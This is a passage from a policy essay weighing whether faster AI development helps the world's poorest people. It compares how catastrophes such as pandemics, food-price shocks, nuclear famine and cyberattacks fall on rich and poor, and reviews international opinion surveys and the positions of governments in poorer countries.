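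Giving priority to the worst-off could still favour faster development if future people will be much better off than today's poor. Suppose each of the 56 million deaths counts ten times as much as the loss of a future life. With a 20 percent risk of extinction in every later century, a one-year delay would then have to cut the risk by about 1 in 90 to be worthwhile, instead of 1 in 900. It is uncertain whether research could achieve that in a year, so the extra weight might change the conclusion. It would not in Bostrom's billion-year scenario, where cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 100 trillion lives on average. A death today would have to count nearly two million times as much as a future life to outweigh that.

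Sufficientarianism fits this question badly. If all that matters is that nobody has less than enough, extinction would achieve that, because nobody would be left. A sufficientarian who thinks extinction is terrible needs another reason, such as the value of good lives in themselves, and that reason would count in favour of future people generally.

Future poverty also depends on how people share AI's gains, and some early choices could last. Ord points out that if the values guiding humanity become fixed, improvements made before then could benefit everyone who lives afterwards. The value of such an improvement grows with the length of the future, while the value of getting AI's benefits a year sooner does not. If a fairer start made the lives of the poor 1 percent better in every later year, within about a century it would have helped them as much as getting the full benefits of AI a year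 early.

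## Whether an AI catastrophe would fall hardest on the poor

Bostrom's formula treats a catastrophe as the death of everyone, so it can't show whether the poor would be hit harder. Many disasters that AI could help cause would leave survivors. Someone might use AI to design a virus, hackers might use it to shut down banks or power stations, a false warning might start a war, or a small group might take power permanently. Whether people died or were ruined would then depend partly on how much money they had.

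### If everyone died

About one in ten of the people killed in an extinction would be extremely poor, the same as their share of humanity. Whether they would lose more than others depends on what counts as a loss.

Suppose an AI catastrophe kills two 20-year-old women, one in Niger who could expect to live another 50 years and one in Canada who could expect another 65. If each of the Canadian's years would have been twice as good as the other woman's, she loses 2.6 times as much. But a prioritarian gives extra weight to the loss of the woman in Niger because she has lived her 20 years in poverty. Her loss counts as larger if that weight exceeds 1.3 when counting only years, or 2.6 when also counting their quality.

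Bostrom's claim that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, despite being younger, is doubtful for the poorest countries. Half of Niger's people are under 16, and a 16-year-old there can expect about 50 more years. Half of Germans are over 45, and a 45-year-old there can expect fewer than 40. So a typical person in Niger would probably lose more years in a catastrophe than a typical German, though fewer than a German of the same age.

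| What counts as the loss | Who loses most from extinction |
|---|---|
| Years left | The young, and so probably the poorest countries on average |
| Years left, adjusted for how good they would be | Mostly young people in rich countries |
| Having had little life so far | Children, most of whom live in poorer countries |
| Never reaching a sufficient life | The extremely poor, and anyone who dies young |

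Gravely ill people lose little by the first two measures, wherever they live. The claim that extremely poor people have less to lose depends on the adjustment for quality of life. That adjustment is hard to make fairly, and a similar step in Jones's model gave a poor woman's life a negative value.

### Pandemics

AI may already make engineered pandemics easier to cause. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they were unable to rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

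Covid is the best-measured recent guide to who would die in a catastrophe. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared deaths in 2020 and 2021 with the number expected without a pandemic. They estimated 14.83 million extra deaths, more than half of them in lower-middle-income countries such as India. Deaths were 22 percent above the expected number in the Americas and in South-East Asia, 17 percent above it in Europe, and only 8 percent above it in Africa. But 6 of the 47 countries in the African region had monthly death counts, so most of the African figure comes from a model.

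These totals do not adjust for age, although Covid mostly killed old people and poor countries have few of them. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities and health system* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) predicted from age, sex and existing illness that Covid would kill 0.11 percent of the people it infected in western Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07 percent in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. The paper treated the African figure as a lower bound because it assumed hospitals as good as those in rich countries.

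Poor countries lost much of this advantage. Brookings' *COVID-19 is a developing country pandemic* calculated that if people of the same age had faced the same risk everywhere, developing countries would have had 69 percent of COVID-19 deaths by May 2021, rather than the estimated 86 percent. These figures imply that a person in a developing country was nearly three times as likely to die of the disease as someone of the same age in a rich one. Part of that gap came from vaccines, which by then had helped cut deaths in rich countries.

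Weak health care and crowded homes explain much of the rest. Levin and Owusu-Boaitey found in *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* that infection was about twice as likely to kill a person of a given age in a developing country as in a high-income one. In most places in developing countries, old people caught the virus about as often as the young because families had few ways to shield them. According to *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*, lower-middle-income countries had 52 percent of the world's excess deaths among people aged 60 and over, though the paper's death rate for this group implies that these countries had less than a third of the world's people of that age.

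People who died of Covid in poorer countries also tended to be younger. In a World Bank working paper, Demombynes, de Walque and colleagues found that people under 65 made up 11 percent of official Covid deaths in high-income countries in 2020, and 54 percent in lower-middle-income ones. Only part of the difference comes from the younger populations of poorer countries. The losses were therefore more unequal in years of life than in deaths.

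The evidence is much better for middle-income countries than for the poorest. It also shows that income alone didn't determine how hard the pandemic hit a region. In *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, the region of central and eastern Europe and central Asia had the highest rate of extra deaths, at 2.7 per 1,000 people a year, three times the rate in high-income countries. Deaths of children under five, most of them in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, kept falling during the pandemic, from 5.21 million in 2019 to 4.66 million in 2021.

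An engineered virus might not spare children. The influenza of 1918 killed many young adults. Murray, Lopez and colleagues found in 2006 that its death rates varied more than thirtyfold between places, and that income explained much of the difference. They estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96 percent of them in the developing world. Antibiotics and vaccines would change that total, but they would reach rich countries first.

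Covid made many survivors poorer. World Bank economists estimated that about 70 million more people fell into extreme poverty in 2020, under the $2.15 line then in use. It was the largest single-year rise since their records began in 1990. Lockdowns had stopped many household surveys, so the economists relied partly on phone interviews and simulations. The poorest 40 percent lost about 4 percent of their income, twice the share that the richest fifth lost. Governments in high-income countries spent enough to cancel the effect on poverty, while those in low- and lower-middle-income countries offset barely a quarter of it.

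### Food prices

Poor people have little room to absorb a rise in prices. Someone who lives on $3.00 a day and spends 60 percent of it on food has $1.20 left for everything else. If food prices rise by half, the same meals cost 90 cents more, which leaves 30 cents. Someone who spends $60 a day, 15 percent of it on food, would pay $4.50 more and have $46.50 left.

A short shock can do lasting harm. Hoddinott and Kinsey followed children in rural Zimbabwe after a drought in the mid-1990s and found that those aged one to two grew 1.5 to 2 centimetres less than they otherwise would have and mostly did not catch up.

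Economists disagree about how many people the food-price rise of 2005 to 2008 made poor. Ivanic and Martin applied the higher prices to household surveys from nine low-income countries and estimated that 105 million more people had become poor. Headey used polls that asked people whether they had been able to afford food, and found that the number who could not had fallen by between 60 million and 250 million. Incomes were growing fast in India and China, and both governments kept world prices out of their own markets.

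Both results can be right, because Ivanic and Martin isolated the effect of prices, while Headey measured the combined effect of everything that happened in those years, including economic growth. A catastrophe would bring the price rise without the growth. When governments hold prices down at home, they also raise them elsewhere. Martin and Anderson attributed about 45 percent of the rise in the world price of rice to governments protecting their own markets, which hurt countries that import rice.

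Some poor people gain when food is expensive. Ivanic, Martin and Zaman estimated that the price rise of late 2010 pushed 68 million people into extreme poverty and lifted 24 million out of it, mainly farmers who sold more food than they bought. The farmer in Niger might gain after a good harvest, but a labourer in Niamey who buys all her food would not.

### Famine after a nuclear war

AI could contribute to a nuclear war, for instance if a faulty system reported an attack that was not happening. In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University estimated how six nuclear wars of different sizes would affect the world's food supply. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years. The researchers used a climate model to simulate the cold, dark and dry conditions that would follow, then used those conditions in models of crops and fisheries. They assumed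 that countries would stop exporting food and that each would distribute what it had to keep as many people alive as possible.

The table shows the change in food available in the second year after the war, assuming people eat half the grain now fed to animals. It leaves out the destruction in the countries that fought.

| Country | Smallest war between India and Pakistan | Largest war between India and Pakistan | War between the United States and Russia |
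|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +71% | −79% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −82% | −100% |
| India | −1% | −18% | −65% |
| Pakistan | −1% | −16% | −84% |
| World | +14% | −37% | −77% |

After the smallest war, Americans have more to eat than before, because the country keeps the food it used to export and people eat grain that would have gone to livestock. The world as a whole has enough food, but 255 million people have none by the end of the second year, because their countries cannot grow enough and nobody sells to them. The researchers expect countries in Africa and the Middle East to suffer badly from the loss of trade.

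The larger wars hit the north hardest, because crops there already grow closer to the coldest temperatures they can survive. After the worst one, more than 5 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model have no food. Poor tropical countries lose a smaller share of their harvest than rich northern ones, but losing two-thirds of it would still cause a famine. The model leaves out the possibility that rich countries would use money or force to get food from elsewhere. More than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world grew enough for everyone, so people seem very unlikely to share what remained evenly.

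In these estimates, the poor are at the greatest disadvantage in a moderate disaster, which the rich can buy or trade their way out of. Wealth protects people less as the disaster gets larger.

### Banks, power and networks

Poor people would be less exposed to some attacks on digital systems. A power cut would barely affect a family without electricity, and faulty AI advice mostly harms people who use AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may vary with a country's AI adoption, infrastructure and institutions. They report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts internet access in low-income countries at 27 percent.

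The costs of past cyberattacks have not always fallen hardest on the poor. In 2017 malware aimed at Ukraine spread through company networks around the world and stopped work at port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk. The US government put the damage at about $10 billion, much of it to large firms in rich countries.

Poor people's lower reliance on digital networks, electricity and banks would protect them only partly. Most Kenyan households use mobile money, so a long failure of the network would leave many of them unable to pay for food. Clinics need power to keep vaccines cold. People with no bank account can also lose their income when banks fail in other countries. The financial crisis of 2008 began in the United States and cut the exports, investment and money from relatives abroad on which poorer countries depended. The World Bank estimated in 2010 that the crisis would leave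 64 million more people in extreme poverty by the end of that year.

### Power in a few hands

A lasting concentration of power is harder to compare with past events. Citizens of rich democracies would have more freedom to lose, and many of the extremely poor already live under rulers they cannot remove. But people without power do badly when food is short. Tens of millions starved in China between 1959 and 1961, nearly all in the countryside. Meng, Qian and Yared found that China grew enough grain in 1959 to feed everyone, but the state took too much of it from the villages.

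Rulers of that time still needed peasants to grow the grain. A group whose machines did the farming and the fighting would have less reason to keep poor people alive. It might still be generous, since feeding everyone would cost it very little, but the poor could do nothing if it chose not to be.

### Who chooses the risk

People in poor countries have little influence over whether any of this happens. Okolo and Raji describe how a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, control the computing power and the leading research, while the United States and the European Union lead in writing the rules. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, but the panel gave only technical feedback and has no power over what companies build. Poor countries cannot veto a pause either. Investors and customers in rich countries, however, would share early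 in the profits and products of faster development, which gives them something in return for the danger.

Poor countries can also do less to prepare. Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to fail sometimes, and say that stronger infrastructure and public institutions can help a society absorb the shock. Poor governments have less money to spend on these, and they could offset little of the shock from Covid.

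This weakens premise 4 for the extremely poor. They would face the same chance of extinction as everyone else, and would probably suffer a larger share of the deaths and hardship from a pandemic, a moderate food crisis or a collapse in trade. The premise is stronger for the cancer patient in Toronto, who could expect a new treatment early and has a good hospital nearby, though a pandemic would be very dangerous for her too.

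How much these unequal losses matter depends on how many lives faster AI development would save. If AI ended all deaths from malaria, tuberculosis and measles, a one-year delay would mean about 1.9 million more deaths. On the 2004 estimate, a pandemic like that of 1918 would kill about 60 million people in developing countries. Getting AI a year sooner would therefore cause as many expected deaths there as it prevented if it raised the chance of such a pandemic by about three percentage points, or by a third of a point for a virus ten times as deadly. If AI prevented 56 million deaths a year, as Bostrom's assumption implies, no believable increase in the chance of a pandemic like 1918's would outweigh the deaths from a year's delay. Someone who expects the smaller gain has to take disasters short of extinction seriously, and many of those disasters would most endanger the people the argument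 for speed is meant to help.

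## What people and governments in poorer countries want

Supporters and opponents of faster AI development both claim to serve people in poorer countries, who have had little part in the debate. Pollsters now regularly ask people in middle-income countries what they think of AI, and governments there have begun to say what they want from it. But none of the large international surveys seems to have asked the very poor whether they would accept a greater risk of catastrophe in return for earlier benefits.

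### What the surveys found

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) is the newest comparison of richer and poorer countries. Pew surveyed 41,113 adults in 35 countries between February and May 2026 and added two surveys of Americans. The table shows separate medians for the 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries.

| Share of adults who | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
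|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Are not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Feel more concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| Feel more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing at all about AI | 9% | 28% |

People in middle-income countries worry less about AI than people in richer countries do, but they are no more excited by it. Few people in any country surveyed expect AI to reduce inequality. In Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), the share of adults who did was below 10 percent in 29 of 37 countries and at most a quarter in the rest.

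A September Gallup survey found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Gallup's own summary, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that the countries with high levels of worry were Western. Pew also surveyed 37 countries, but found more people mainly excited than mainly concerned only in Israel. The lists of countries differ, but much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and in the median country 41 percent did.

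The regional pattern is fairly consistent, though. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the polling company's latest yearly AI Monitor, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. The survey cited earlier by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in richer ones. Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that 83 percent of everyone surveyed expected a wide range of benefits, though 58 percent thought the technology untrustworthy. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), found that 70 percent think AI needs regulation.

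### Whom the surveys miss

The Melbourne study's respondents in emerging economies may not have been typical of people there. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), they reported more AI training and better understanding of AI than respondents in advanced economies. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which used face-to-face interviews in ten countries, found almost the opposite. Only 12 percent of Kenyans and 14 percent of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with 52 percent of French people, whom Pew interviewed by phone.

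The likely explanation is that the Melbourne researchers recruited people through online panels. Such panels resemble the population reasonably well in rich countries, but in poorer ones they mostly contain people who live in cities, went to secondary school and own a computer or a good phone. Ipsos warns that the samples for its global surveys represent the more "connected" part of the population in countries such as South Africa and Indonesia. Two-thirds of the people in the Melbourne study used AI regularly, while very few people in low-income countries even use email.

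Face-to-face surveys reach more poor people, but they rarely take place in the poorest countries. None of the 36 countries in Pew's comparison is low-income, so it leaves out the farmer in Niger. One exception is the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed about 125,000 people in 121 countries in 2021, many of them low-income. It asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39 percent said help and 28 percent said harm. Eastern, northern and southern Africa were among the most pessimistic regions. The poll was conducted before ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed a lot since, but the results are a reason not to assume that people in Niger share the optimism of middle-income Asia.

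### Education, age and awareness

People in poorer countries worry less about AI than people in richer ones, but within a given country, poorer people often worry more. Pew Research Center found that adults with less education and lower household incomes were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Optimism in India overall may therefore not extend to poor Indians.

In 15 countries, people aged 50 and over were also more likely than people under 35 to be mainly concerned. Bostrom argues that the old and the poor should want advanced AI soonest, since they have less time to wait for it, yet worry is more common in both groups. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life. A 70-year-old who dislikes talking to a chatbot at her bank might still want AI to help cure her heart disease.

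Part of this worry comes from lack of awareness. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) found that older adults had heard less about AI than young ones in every country where it could compare them. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) found that people with lower incomes had heard less than those with higher incomes almost everywhere. In the Philippines, 53 percent of people with higher incomes had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26 percent of those with lower incomes. In Bangladesh, 4 percent of all adults had heard a lot about it. People who know more about AI tend to feel better about it in general, although in about half of the countries they are also more likely to expect it to destroy jobs.

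Ignorance explains only a small part of why fewer people in middle-income countries expect AI to reduce jobs. Leaving out everyone who was unsure, about 71 percent of adults in rich countries and about 55 percent in middle-income countries expect fewer jobs, which shrinks the gap from 19 points to 16. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different countries. People in middle-income countries may be right that AI threatens fewer jobs where most work is manual, as the World Bank also thinks.

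Answers from people who know nothing about AI call for more caution. In Kenya, 49 percent of adults told Pew in 2025 that they had heard nothing about AI, but only 10 percent gave no answer when Pew asked how it made them feel. At least 39 percent therefore gave an opinion on something they knew only from the interviewer's one-sentence description. Their answers probably reflect their attitude to new technology, or to the interviewer, more than any view about AI.

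Questions about regulation have the same weakness, because people's answers seem largely to reflect what they think of each government. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found that across 12 mostly middle-income countries, a median of 43 percent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the European Union. About eight in ten Bangladeshis and Pakistanis trusted their own country to do it. In Peru, 57 percent of people who liked China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 percent of those who did not.

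### Expecting benefits and accepting risk

Someone can expect AI to help her family and still want developers to take their time, and someone who thinks AI is harmful on the whole might want it sooner because her son is dying. So a survey would support premise 4 only if it showed that the worst-off would accept more danger to get AI sooner.

The closest international poll to this is a survey of 21 countries that Ipsos (2026) carried out for Google. Respondents preferred promoting advances through AI to protecting the industries it affects. They were choosing between progress and jobs, with no mention of catastrophe, and Google had an interest in the result. Most polls about the pace of AI development come from the United States. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, found that 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed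 it up. The poll gave voters no estimate of how slowing down would affect patients.

A better survey question would state both the benefit and the risk of faster development. For example, an interviewer might say that a good malaria vaccine would reach the village in 2033 with fast development and in 2035 with slow development, but that the fast course carries a 5 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills everyone, compared with 4 in 100 for the slow course. Researchers would give different people different numbers and see where they switch, then work out how much extra danger people accept for each year saved.

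A year's delay might lead to a number of deaths equal to 1 in 4,200 people alive today if AI ended only malaria, tuberculosis and measles, or 1 in 140 on Bostrom's assumption about mortality. The extra risks presented in a survey question should cover at least that range, which is hard to do because few people have a feel for the difference between those two figures. Interviewers can use pictures with shaded dots, but some respondents will still treat both risks as "small". The question would also need to distinguish a pause in frontier training from a ban on apps that farmers already have, and interviewers would need to visit hospital wards and places like rural Niger.

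In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight, with funding from GiveWell, asked nearly 2,000 poor people in Kenya and Ghana to choose between programmes that saved lives and programmes that gave families cash. More than a third chose to save a single life even when the alternative was thousands of cash grants. GiveWell gave their answers some weight, alongside the views of its donors and staff, in deciding which charities to recommend. The result is evidence against the idea that very poor people place little value on life. It suggests that they might accept some risk for a vaccine but much less for faster growth, though the survey did not ask about AI.

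### What governments have asked for

Governments in poorer countries mostly ask for access to AI. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in a series of international AI summits held in a developing country. Latif reports that it produced over $200 billion in investment pledges and deals, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. Latif's example of useful AI is a programme that texted forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. She wants governments to be able to judge the tools they adopt, and regards the summit's New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments as a start.

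The leaders of BRICS, a group of eleven countries including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi in September, at about the time Amodei published his call for pacing. In a declaration quoted in the Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*, they called AI an "immense opportunity" for growth. They wanted international cooperation to widen access to AI while keeping it safe and reducing its risks. China's president, Xi Jinping, offered an open-source community, training courses and help with building smart factories.

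The Irish Times sums up the mood as "AI might kill us all but we want it now". These governments want to use AI now in farms, clinics, factories and public offices, but the quoted passage contains no request that OpenAI or Anthropic train larger models sooner. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, supported Amodei's call for outside checks and government oversight of AI companies. He said that countries should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly" and hoped that AI would help to reduce poverty.

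Pacing could still conflict with access, depending on who designs it. Amodei wants the United States to further restrict China's supply of advanced chips and to protect the American lead while the frontier slows. Many of the open-weight models that a ministry in Addis Ababa can download and adapt are Chinese. A plan that slowed Chinese developers most would therefore affect the models that poorer countries can get most easily, and their governments could reasonably suspect Americans of protecting a market. A training limit that applied equally to everyone would not affect existing open models.

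African governments have concentrated on their own use of AI. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which ministers endorsed in Ghana in July 2024. It aims to spread the benefits of AI, build skills and infrastructure, reduce risks, and encourage cooperation with companies and between countries. It sorts risks into four kinds:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that use up scarce water
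- system-level risks, such as bias and misuse of personal data
- structural risks, including unemployment and unequal access
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of local knowledge

This list does not include extinction or engineered pandemics. A continental body with no frontier developers has little control over those dangers and much more over a data centre's water supply, so the omission need not mean it is indifferent to catastrophe.

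Some African lawmakers have proposed rules that would slow AI tools. A Nigerian bill that passed its second reading in December 2024 would require risk assessments and set penalties. A Kenyan bill from 2023 would require licences for robotics and AI, and its critics warn that it could hold back innovation. Rules like these would affect a small company that makes farming apps much sooner than a pause in AI development in California would, so people who want faster AI development to help poor Kenyans have reason to examine the Kenyan bill.

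### Who can speak for the worst-off

Governments represent their poorest citizens only to the extent that they have to listen to them. Some BRICS members hold no free elections, and ministers in any country may be thinking of data centres and urban jobs when they praise AI. Campaigners may not represent the poor either. In the dispute over Golden Rice, the farmers' network Masipag and the public institute PhilRice both claimed to act for poor Filipinos, but Masipag opposed the crop and PhilRice supported it.

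The philosopher Linda Alcoff argued in "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991) that speaking for people less powerful than oneself is risky, because listeners may hear the speaker's concerns in place of theirs. But silence can also leave people worse off, so she wanted outsiders who speak to consider the effect of their words and answer for it. By that standard, a Californian investor or a safety researcher who invokes the poor should be able to say which poor people they have asked.

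Gravely ill people in rich countries can often speak for themselves. AIDS activists did so effectively in the 1980s, and some later asked the FDA to go more slowly, which outsiders would not have guessed from the first protests.

What people say they want is not always a good guide to their interests. The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, who were among the most deprived people in that society and had learned to expect little. Someone who has never seen a working hospital may likewise ask for less from AI than it could provide.

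Outsiders make mistakes too. The people who would have decided for the hospital patients in Bostrom's example misjudged the patients' wishes. Jones's formula could give a very poor woman's life a negative value.

Researchers can sensibly rely on the worst-off for values and on evidence for facts. The farmer in Niger has better standing than any economist to weigh a year of a child's health against a small danger to the whole village. But she cannot know whether the risk from AI is 0.4 percent or 20 percent, or when a new drug would reach Niger. Researchers could combine the trade she would accept with the best estimates of the risk and the timing. Her answer would not bind everyone else who would share the danger, but it would replace a guess in premise 4 with what she said.

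A 25-year-old with three children and a man dying of tuberculosis are both among the worst-off, and they might reasonably disagree about whether to wait. If most of the worst-off preferred caution, premise 5 would count against speed, because anyone who gives their claims special weight could hardly ignore that preference.
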